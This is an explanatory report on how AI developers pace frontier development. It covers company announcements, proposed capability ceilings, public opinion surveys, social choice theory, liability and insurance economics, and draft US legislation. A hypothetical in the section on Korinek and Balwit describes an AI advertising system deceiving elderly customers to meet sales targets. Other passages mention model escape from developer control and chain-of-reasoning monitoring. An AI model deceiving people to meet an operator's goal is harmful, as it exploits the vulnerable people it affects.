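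These launches don't prove that they ignored their own advice. Developers usually start work on a model months before they release it, so many of the decisions behind the launches probably predated Amodei's essay. Neon was a mid-tier model, and Google promoted its speed and lower cost as well as its abilities. Amodei had also said that progress would still seem fast under his plan. The rate at which each company's most capable internal model improved would be a better measure of pacing, but outsiders cannot observe it.

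Investors gave the companies a reason to keep releasing models. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in what KTVU calls the largest offering on record. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company that held back a flagship model in those weeks would have had to explain the decision to the investors valuing its shares.

### A proposed ceiling

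On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity to measure what a joint agreement would limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower value means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the values OpenAI published, which are on a logarithmic scale. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a value of L means that the model assigned an average probability of exp(−L) to the piece of text that actually comes next.

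| | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki proposed that developers commit to staying within agreed limits until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written chain of reasoning.

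An agreed ceiling would avoid the problem of an unknown danger threshold, but developers would still need a reason to respect it, and Pachocki's proposal includes no penalty. The proposal also sets no initial limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), it does not specify what the milestone would be or who would verify it.

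Pachocki concedes that the measure is imperfect. Developers test their models on different texts, and a model can become more capable by reasoning step by step without lowering its perplexity. A company at the ceiling could therefore keep racing by other means, much as Genentech found a way round the strictest DNA rules. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders cannot check OpenAI's own figures because they come from its internal code.

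By publishing the figures, OpenAI showed its rivals how far it had got, and Pachocki acknowledged that this had a drawback. In the models above, such openness can support restraint if developers then agree on a limit, but may make them less careful if they don't.

### The announcements of 30 November

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of data. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

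IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another while tests continued. Smaller research projects went on as before. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic said that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's September pause. Part of the benefit is still private, since better security protects the company's most valuable property. But Amodei said leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead. In Gan's model, racing labs would refuse even a one-month delay unless it greatly reduced the danger. By that model, Anthropic either expected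 the six weeks to reduce the danger greatly or lost less by waiting than the model assumes, perhaps because its other research continued.

Anthropic also planned to try waiting 14 days before using any newly trained model that advanced its capabilities to help develop a more powerful one. Amodei's five principles for legislation include a legally required initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic planned to adopt on its own was less than a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. Both a conditional cooperator and a company that wanted credit for restraint without giving up much would behave this way.

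OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each agreed level, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argued that with common standards, a company would not fall behind by being more careful than others.

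They cited the September pause as a costly choice that OpenAI had made without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. InfoCom notes that they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Republic World quotes a statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI would decide when this applied, as it would with the clause in its charter about assisting a competitor.

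### Would slowing down serve the leading firms?

Several critics doubt that the companies should have any part in setting the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere, but said that all his September proposals benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they hindered it. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and observed that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's share offering. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering.

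Karpf's most specific objection is to embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they would hardly be independent if AI companies' funders paid them as much as the companies' engineers earn, and that if they earned a fifth as much, many would eventually apply for jobs at the companies they were checking. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

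The first few months partly support him. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz reports that the companies have given evaluators some access, but not the full employee-like access they promised, in part because they want to protect their intellectual property. Yet METR and Redwood found important flaws in OpenAI's systems, so outside evaluators can be useful even without legal powers. They would be in a stronger position if they could also insist on checking the fixes.

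The charge of self-interest predates the 2026 proposals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the company being regulated. Amodei replied that the California safety law Anthropic supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That answers the complaint that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, but does little to address whether it sought an advantage over large rivals. In his November essay he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. He wants regulators to be able to block training and releases, and he wants companies to remain open to lawsuits even if they comply with a new law.

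Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on how it works. If every developer has to slow down by the same proportion, nobody can use the slowdown to catch up, and the leader stays ahead. But under a ceiling such as Pachocki's, the leader reaches the limit first and has to wait while others close the gap. The critics' suspicion therefore applies best to uniform slowdowns. Even a uniform slowdown may benefit the public as well as the company that proposes it, just as the ban on CFCs benefited both the public and the producers that could sell substitutes.

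Those who want a ban make nearly the opposite complaint, that the companies are offering far too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. These writers disagree with Amodei mainly about what an extra year or two would achieve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that paces moves as fast as safety advances, so if safety research makes no progress, pacing is the same as pausing.

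Amodei replied in November that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Anthropic would notice in time that it could not build AI safely, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would reject even a universal pause, the absence of one is not a coordination failure from his point of view, and only the failure to pace development would be. In January, though, he had sided with Hassabis on a universal pause.

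A simple calculation supports the fear of losing to China. Amodei estimated that American models were generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he hopes to gain an extra year or two. If only the democracies slowed down by that much, China could catch up or move ahead. Anyone who thinks, as Aschenbrenner did, that a country a few months behind might never recover will consider this an unacceptable risk.

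Amodei would use export controls on advanced chips to hold China back while his third step, coordination with Beijing, proceeds. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates. On either estimate, the United States could delay for six weeks and keep its lead. It could carry out the full plan and stay ahead only if China also slows down or the controls widen the gap considerably.

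### Which game were the companies playing?

The companies' statements cannot show whether they were in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer would have reason to call for joint restraint in either game.

Anthropic's delay is more informative, because in a prisoner's dilemma a developer never gains by holding back alone. The delay doesn't fit a simple stag hunt very well either, since Anthropic had no assurance that its rivals would wait. In both games, however, a player can only hold back fully or not at all. A company can also hold back a little, accept a tolerable loss and watch what the others do. This behavior is closest to Fischbacher and Gächter's imperfect conditional cooperation, which declined in the laboratory unless players could punish each other.

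Tan predicted that a limited disaster would not slow the race. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, yet Amodei named it as one of his two reasons for changing course. Under Tan's model, this response is possible only if developers learned from the attack that a disaster was more likely, not merely that it would be damaging. In line with Tan's prediction, however, OpenAI was training again after 11 days, and the attack led to no joint limit.

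Other causes could explain much of this conduct, because the companies were dealing with embarrassing incidents, nervous investors and an alarmed public at the same time. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its share offering. It may have chosen that timing to avoid frightening investors, or because it finished reviewing its safeguards at the end of November.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have started pretraining in November. A company that delays one large training run can also use the computing power for something else. Google said nothing for months about its May break-ins, which shows that companies may disclose unwelcome facts late. Evaluators with real access could check some of the companies' claims, including whether a paused training run had stopped.

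It is also too early to tell whether rivals will slow down in response to Anthropic, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect, or respond only modestly, as in Gan's model. The two games differ on whether a developer would slow down if it could verify that all its main rivals were doing the same, and no developer has yet faced that choice.

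## Surveys and deliberation on what people want

A race between developers is a collective failure only if the people it affects would prefer a different outcome. Some fear for their jobs, some fear a catastrophe, and some want the cures that faster research might bring, so they may not share a goal.

### What Americans want

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said it was developing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar figure, 63 per cent, for February, so the AI break-ins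 of the summer may not have changed many minds. The two polls are not strictly comparable, because Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did.

Support for a policy depends on the alternatives people are offered. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68 per cent of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently, while 25 per cent opposed it. But in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative, including a ban. Many people who would accept a ban if it were the only proposal may therefore prefer something milder. The institute favours regulation, but it paired most options with the strongest objection to them,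 which makes its results harder to dismiss as the product of a leading question.

Poll results are mixed on whether Americans would slow AI development at the risk of falling behind China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters favored careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reports a similar preference among 1,741 registered voters. But in *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), a poll of 2,051 adults, most people wanted to slow AI down and also thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

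Wanting caution and wanting to stay ahead of China are compatible if both countries slow down. To learn whether the public would support an agreement, a pollster would have to ask whether people would support slowing down if China did too, and whether they would if it did not. A question that makes people choose between caution and staying ahead covers only the case where China does not slow down.

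People can want AI to be regulated without trusting their government to do it. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country covered, compared with an average of 54 per cent.

### China and other countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw pairs of hypothetical proposals and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

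People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Because some pairs of proposals shared the same aim, this implies that people chose safety about 60 per cent of the time when the aims differed. The preferences for government rules and for international rules were about a quarter as strong.

International rules had the least support in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an agreement. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, while respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules. China was among the countries with the highest support for regulating AI in general, but its respondents' preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The proposals covered AI in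 workplaces, policing and warfare, so the responses are only indirect evidence of people's views on the speed of frontier development.

A second Chinese survey suggests that people there worry more about competition with the United States than about losing control of AI. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy surveyed 2,000 adults online for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). About 30 per cent rated uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI a high or very high threat to China. Sixty per cent gave that rating to strategic competition with the United States, and 44 per cent to a technological blockade.

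### What AI researchers want

AI researchers are more divided about speed than the American public. The largest survey of AI researchers, run by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, found that about 35 per cent thought slower progress would be best for humanity, 27 per cent preferred the current speed and 38 per cent wanted it faster. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so those who wanted faster progress were not just worried about being overtaken by rivals. But the survey predates the systems that led Amodei to change his mind about slowing down, and researchers may have changed their minds too.

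*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the same survey's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered that version of the question, the median was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave much higher numbers. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of around 50 per cent before it began, so estimates can depend heavily on who answers.

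Some of the disagreement among experts may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. People who already worry have more reason to read about safety, so this doesn't show that learning about it makes people worry.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the researchers disagreed about how soon it might happen and how to govern it.

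### What people think others want

A group can remain in an outcome most of its members reject if they underestimate each other's willingness to cooperate. Suppose 80 per cent of a group would cooperate if they expected others to, but everyone believes that only 40 per cent would. In the stag hunt from the opening section, a player cooperates only if they think the chance that the other will cooperate is above 60 per cent. So nobody cooperates, and each person takes the others' inaction as proof that they never wanted to cooperate. Psychologists call this kind of shared mistake pluralistic ignorance.

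Publishing the true figure could be enough to get a group in a stag hunt to cooperate, which is one reason the AI employees' public statement of July 2026 might matter.

People can greatly underestimate public support for a policy. In a survey of 6,119 Americans, between 66 and 80 per cent supported major climate policies, but the average guess was only 37 to 43 per cent. Researchers who surveyed the United States and China found that citizens and elites in both countries underestimated support for climate action. When people learned the true figures, their own support rose.

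Comparable measurements for AI are hard to find. The nearest are survey questions about the rival country's position and intentions. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was. If Amodei is right that American models are 6 to 12 months ahead, three times as many Americans wrongly think China leads as correctly think the United States does. People who think their country is behind may reject a slowdown they would accept if they knew it was ahead.

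In a Center for International Security and Strategy survey, 79 per cent of Chinese respondents said that the United States was trying to contain China's rise, and only 15 per cent said that it hoped to cooperate for common prosperity. Yet the Jamestown Foundation's *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI?* describes a 2024 survey of 1,028 students at two elite Chinese universities, in which about 61 per cent said that AI would not be developed safely unless the two countries cooperated. The samples are very different, but the results are consistent with people wanting an agreement and doubting that the other side wants one.

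Pollsters could test this directly by asking people in both countries whether they would support a joint slowdown with reliable inspections, and what share of people in the other country they think would support it. The beliefs of officials and company leaders probably matter more than the public's, but are harder to survey.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Even if everyone knew what everyone else wanted, the group might have no consistent preference. Suppose three voters rank three policies:

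| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Full speed | Slower | Ban |
| **Ben** | Slower | Ban | Full speed |
| **Carla** | Ban | Full speed | Slower |

Carla ranks slower development last because she thinks this half-measure would give up the country's lead without removing the danger. Ann and Carla prefer full speed to slower development, Ann and Ben prefer slower development to a ban, and Ben and Carla prefer a ban to full speed. Each policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order of voting can decide the result. If the first vote is between full speed and slower development, full speed wins and then loses to the ban. If the first vote is between slower development and the ban, slower development wins and then loses to full speed.

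The cycle disappears if Carla's second choice is slower development. All three voters then prefer policies closer to their favourite on a line from least to most restrictive, and slower development beats both alternatives. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority voting produces no cycle when everyone's preferences follow a line this way. American opinion may be close to this case, because mandatory standards beat each alternative head to head in the AI Policy Institute survey. A different list of options could still produce a cycle.

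In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem is about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking, whatever the individual rankings happen to be. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
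- The collective order of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

People can have common interests even though Arrow's theorem holds. A rule can work well for the opinions people actually hold even if it would fail for some they might have held. Arrow's framework also uses only rankings, so the theorem doesn't rule out methods that consider how strongly people feel, if the strength of those feelings can be compared between people. And when everyone prefers one outcome to another, his first condition requires the collective ranking to agree. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, so the collective ranking must too. The theorem matters more when the players must then choose among several forms of cooperation that favour different people.

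### Whose goals an AI system serves

Voters' wishes also matter for what AI systems do once companies have built them. In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also respects the goals of everyone it affects.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to write advertisements. If the system sells fewer products than the company wanted because it misunderstood its instructions, it has a direct alignment problem, which engineers may be able to fix. A system that meets the company's sales goal by deceiving elderly customers is directly aligned but not socially aligned, and better engineering alone would make it deceive people more effectively. Korinek and Balwit treat such harm as an externality, so they look to laws and social norms, both for the people who build and operate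 AI and for the systems themselves.

If every developer learned to make its systems obey, the danger of losing control would shrink, but rival companies and states would each have a more dependable tool to use against the others. Social alignment also requires a way to weigh the goals of people who disagree. Korinek and Balwit's definition specifies whose goals count but not how much weight each should get.

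### Looking for shared goals by deliberation

Surveys record the opinions people already have. Two research teams, both with members from AI companies, have tried to find or create agreement instead.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. A constitution here is a list of principles that a model learns to follow in training. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Software sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers kept statements that had broad support in both. The resulting constitution overlapped by roughly half with the one Anthropic had written itself.

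The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested.

The method reaches agreement partly by leaving out statements that divide people. The two groups disagreed about whether to put individual liberty above collective welfare, so the constitution does not settle that question. The researchers also had to remove some statements, merge others and rewrite the rest for training, which gave them considerable influence. All the participants were American, although people around the world use such models. Anthropic alone decided how to use the results. It later added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of the Claude 3 models.

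Participants in that experiment voted on each other's statements but did not discuss them. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to a discussion in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

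People preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms rather than just repeating the majority's view. However, the human mediators were not professionals, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the system would do against a skilled one. The system also did not check facts, so a group could converge on a mistake. An AI company that ran such a system for a debate about AI policy would have an interest in the outcome.

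In both experiments, agreeing cost participants nothing. Endorsing the same statement about AI would not remove anyone's incentive to free ride.

### People who cannot vote or bargain

People who do not exist yet cannot take part in deliberation, though an AI catastrophe could harm them or prevent them from being born, and well-managed AI could benefit them for centuries. Like the later players in the intergenerational goods game, they depend on the goodwill of the people who decide before them.

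In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill argue that governments neglect future people partly because politicians must win the next election. They propose four reforms:

- Research institutes inside government would study long-term trends and inform lawmakers about them.
- Posterity impact assessments would require the government to examine how a proposed law might affect later generations, much as environmental assessments do for construction projects.
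- Futures assemblies of citizens chosen by lot would consult experts and advise on behalf of future people.
- A second legislative chamber, also chosen by lot, would represent future generations and share in making laws.

The first three would mainly supply information and advice. They would help if governments neglect the future out of ignorance, but much less if politicians know the consequences and have stronger reasons to ignore them. The fourth would change who holds power, so existing legislators are unlikely to accept it.

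Choosing members by lot means they don't have to seek re-election, but it does not make them care about the distant future or know what people will want then. A member who opposes AI and a member who wants it sooner could both claim to speak for future generations. John and MacAskill discuss rewarding members later according to how well their decisions turned out. This gives members a reason to consider effects only up to the date of the assessment.

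Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a commissioner to advise and monitor those bodies. They must follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot veto a decision.

The best-known case is a motorway around Newport that would have cost about £1.4 billion. The commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, and in 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it against the advice of a planning inspector. Drakeford cited both the cost and the environmental damage, so it is unclear how much difference Howe made, and there is no way to observe what Wales would have done without a commissioner. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales found examples of public bodies that had changed the way they worked, but concluded that the Act was not driving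 the system-wide change it was meant to bring about.

Offices of this kind also depend on the politicians they are supposed to restrain. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not replace him when his term ended in 2006. Hungary's parliament set up an independent office for a similar commissioner in 2008 and merged it into the general ombudsman's office about four years later.

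## National rules that change developers' incentives

Many American voters would accept mandatory safety standards, but a standard affects a developer's behavior only if the developer would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Governments can change that balance in several ways, and the best one depends on the failure they want to correct. For example, making companies pay for accidents does little to reduce their fear of being overtaken, and letting them agree to slow down doesn't give any of them a reason to keep the agreement.

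### Making developers pay for harm to others

When a company's decisions harm other people, the usual legal remedy is liability, which makes the company pay for the damage. Suppose a developer can spend $400 million on precautions that would cut the chance of a major accident from 2 to 1 per cent. The accident would do $100 billion of damage, all of it to other people. The precautions are worth taking, because they reduce the expected damage by $1 billion. But the developer has only $20 billion in assets, so it cannot pay more than that.

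| Rule | Most that the developer and its insurer would pay | Expected saving from the precautions | Does the developer take them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0 | No |
| Liability alone | $20 billion | $200 million | No |
| Liability and $50 billion of compulsory insurance | $70 billion | $700 million | Yes |
| Liability, if the developer could pay everything | $100 billion | $1 billion | Yes |

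Under liability alone, the developer would make the same choice if the accident did $1 trillion of damage, because it would still lose only $20 billion. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The largest AI companies are worth far more than $20 billion, but some disasters would bankrupt any company. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion.

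Insurance helps in this example only if the insurer charges a careful developer less. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks in the United States and found evidence that such pricing works. When one state closed its public clean-up fund, tank owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for old and badly equipped tanks. This gave owners a reason to replace those tanks, and costly leaks fell by more than 20 per cent.

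Insurers could use long records of leaking tanks to set prices, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes. A single fault in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A government could cover the largest losses, as it partly does for nuclear power, but it would then have to set the premiums. If it charged every developer the same premium, it would remove the incentive that insurance was supposed to create.

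In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that when a company causes a smaller accident, courts also charge it for the risk it took of a disaster too large to compensate. Suppose a careless decision creates a 10 per cent chance of a $50 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million. If the court adds $100 million to the damages for the smaller accident, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the company's expected payment rises by the same $10 million.

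This method requires a court to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, it would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages, or 200 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The method also fails if a catastrophe comes without smaller accidents first.

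Some writers think existing liability law is enough for now. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, argues that American courts already apply it to AI, so Congress should require developers to disclose their safety practices and bar certain state AI laws for three years. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he would hold a company responsible for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if it had obeyed every AI regulation.

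Courts can find that a developer failed to take "reasonable care" even if its competitors were no more careful. Otherwise, an industry in a race could lower the standard for all its members. In a 1932 American case, a court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although most of the industry did not carry them either. But judges know much less about how to build a safe AI system than they did about radios, which is one reason to have regulators set standards in advance.

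### From published promises to enforceable rules

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives companies' safety promises some legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who warn about catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, which addresses part of the commitment problem.

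SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and even the smallest company subject to the full rules has that much revenue in less than a day. Each company also writes its own framework. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own scaling policy alongside it. He expects that a company that wanted to mislead the public could do the same with mandatory risk reports.

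The five principles in Amodei's November essay would go much further. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes what they would require of frontier developers:

- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed firms would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
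- Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would stop the training or deployment of models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei leaves a qualified agency to set those capability levels and doesn't suggest what they should be. He prefers them to limits on computing power, presumably because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same chips.

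Congress has other proposals to choose from. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises.

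| | Who faces the strictest rules | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The law requires no outside audit | The law gives nobody this power |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years | A licensed verifier, every six months | The federal government |
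| **Anthropic's draft** | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| **Amodei's essay** | Frontier developers | Agencies or licensed firms, and embedded evaluators | Regulators |

Anthropic's draft is considerably weaker than its chief executive's essay. Under the draft, a judge could stop a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The draft would override some state laws, whereas Amodei wrote a month later that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI,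 a legal research organisation, said the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The company could answer him by backing a bill that contains the five principles.

High thresholds protect small companies from the cost of audits. The FRONTIER Act requires less of developers that have between $50 million and $5 billion in revenue and spend enough on development. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that these companies must still publish a safety framework and follow it. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a small company that found a cheap way to build a very capable model could escape the strictest rules. If everyone's safety depends on the least safe developer, one such company would be enough to endanger everyone. A capability test that applied to any developer would close this gap,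 though each small company near the threshold would have to pay for the test.

### What happens when the deadline passes

Mandatory testing gives regulators little control if a company can release its model whatever they find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a US government centre must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so the rule's strength depends on the centre having enough staff to finish on time.

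Suppose the centre can evaluate ten models a year and developers submit twenty. If models are approved automatically when the centre misses its deadline, ten will be released without a full evaluation, and the companies will have no reason to complain about the delay. Automatic refusal would hold back those ten models and give the companies a strong reason to ask Congress for more evaluators. It is safer, but an understaffed centre could then keep useful products off the market for months.

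An executive order of June 2026 is much less demanding. It invites developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Officials have also blocked access to models without a law written for that purpose. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic said US export controls forced it to halt access to two of its models from 12 to 30 June. LawAI objects that such powers may be legally doubtful, were not written for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. A clear legal power to block access, with published criteria and a right of appeal, could therefore protect developers as well as the public.

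The most serious doubt about licensing is whether anyone can tell which models to block. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted in Common Dreams. A test can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot prove that a model has none. This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker reason not to test at all, because a regulator is still better off being able to act on a failed test.

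### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would choose its own verifier. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Both rules would leave the evaluator with a reason to please the company, which could hire someone else next time.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested audit reforms in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and checked by a second team. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants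 polluted less.

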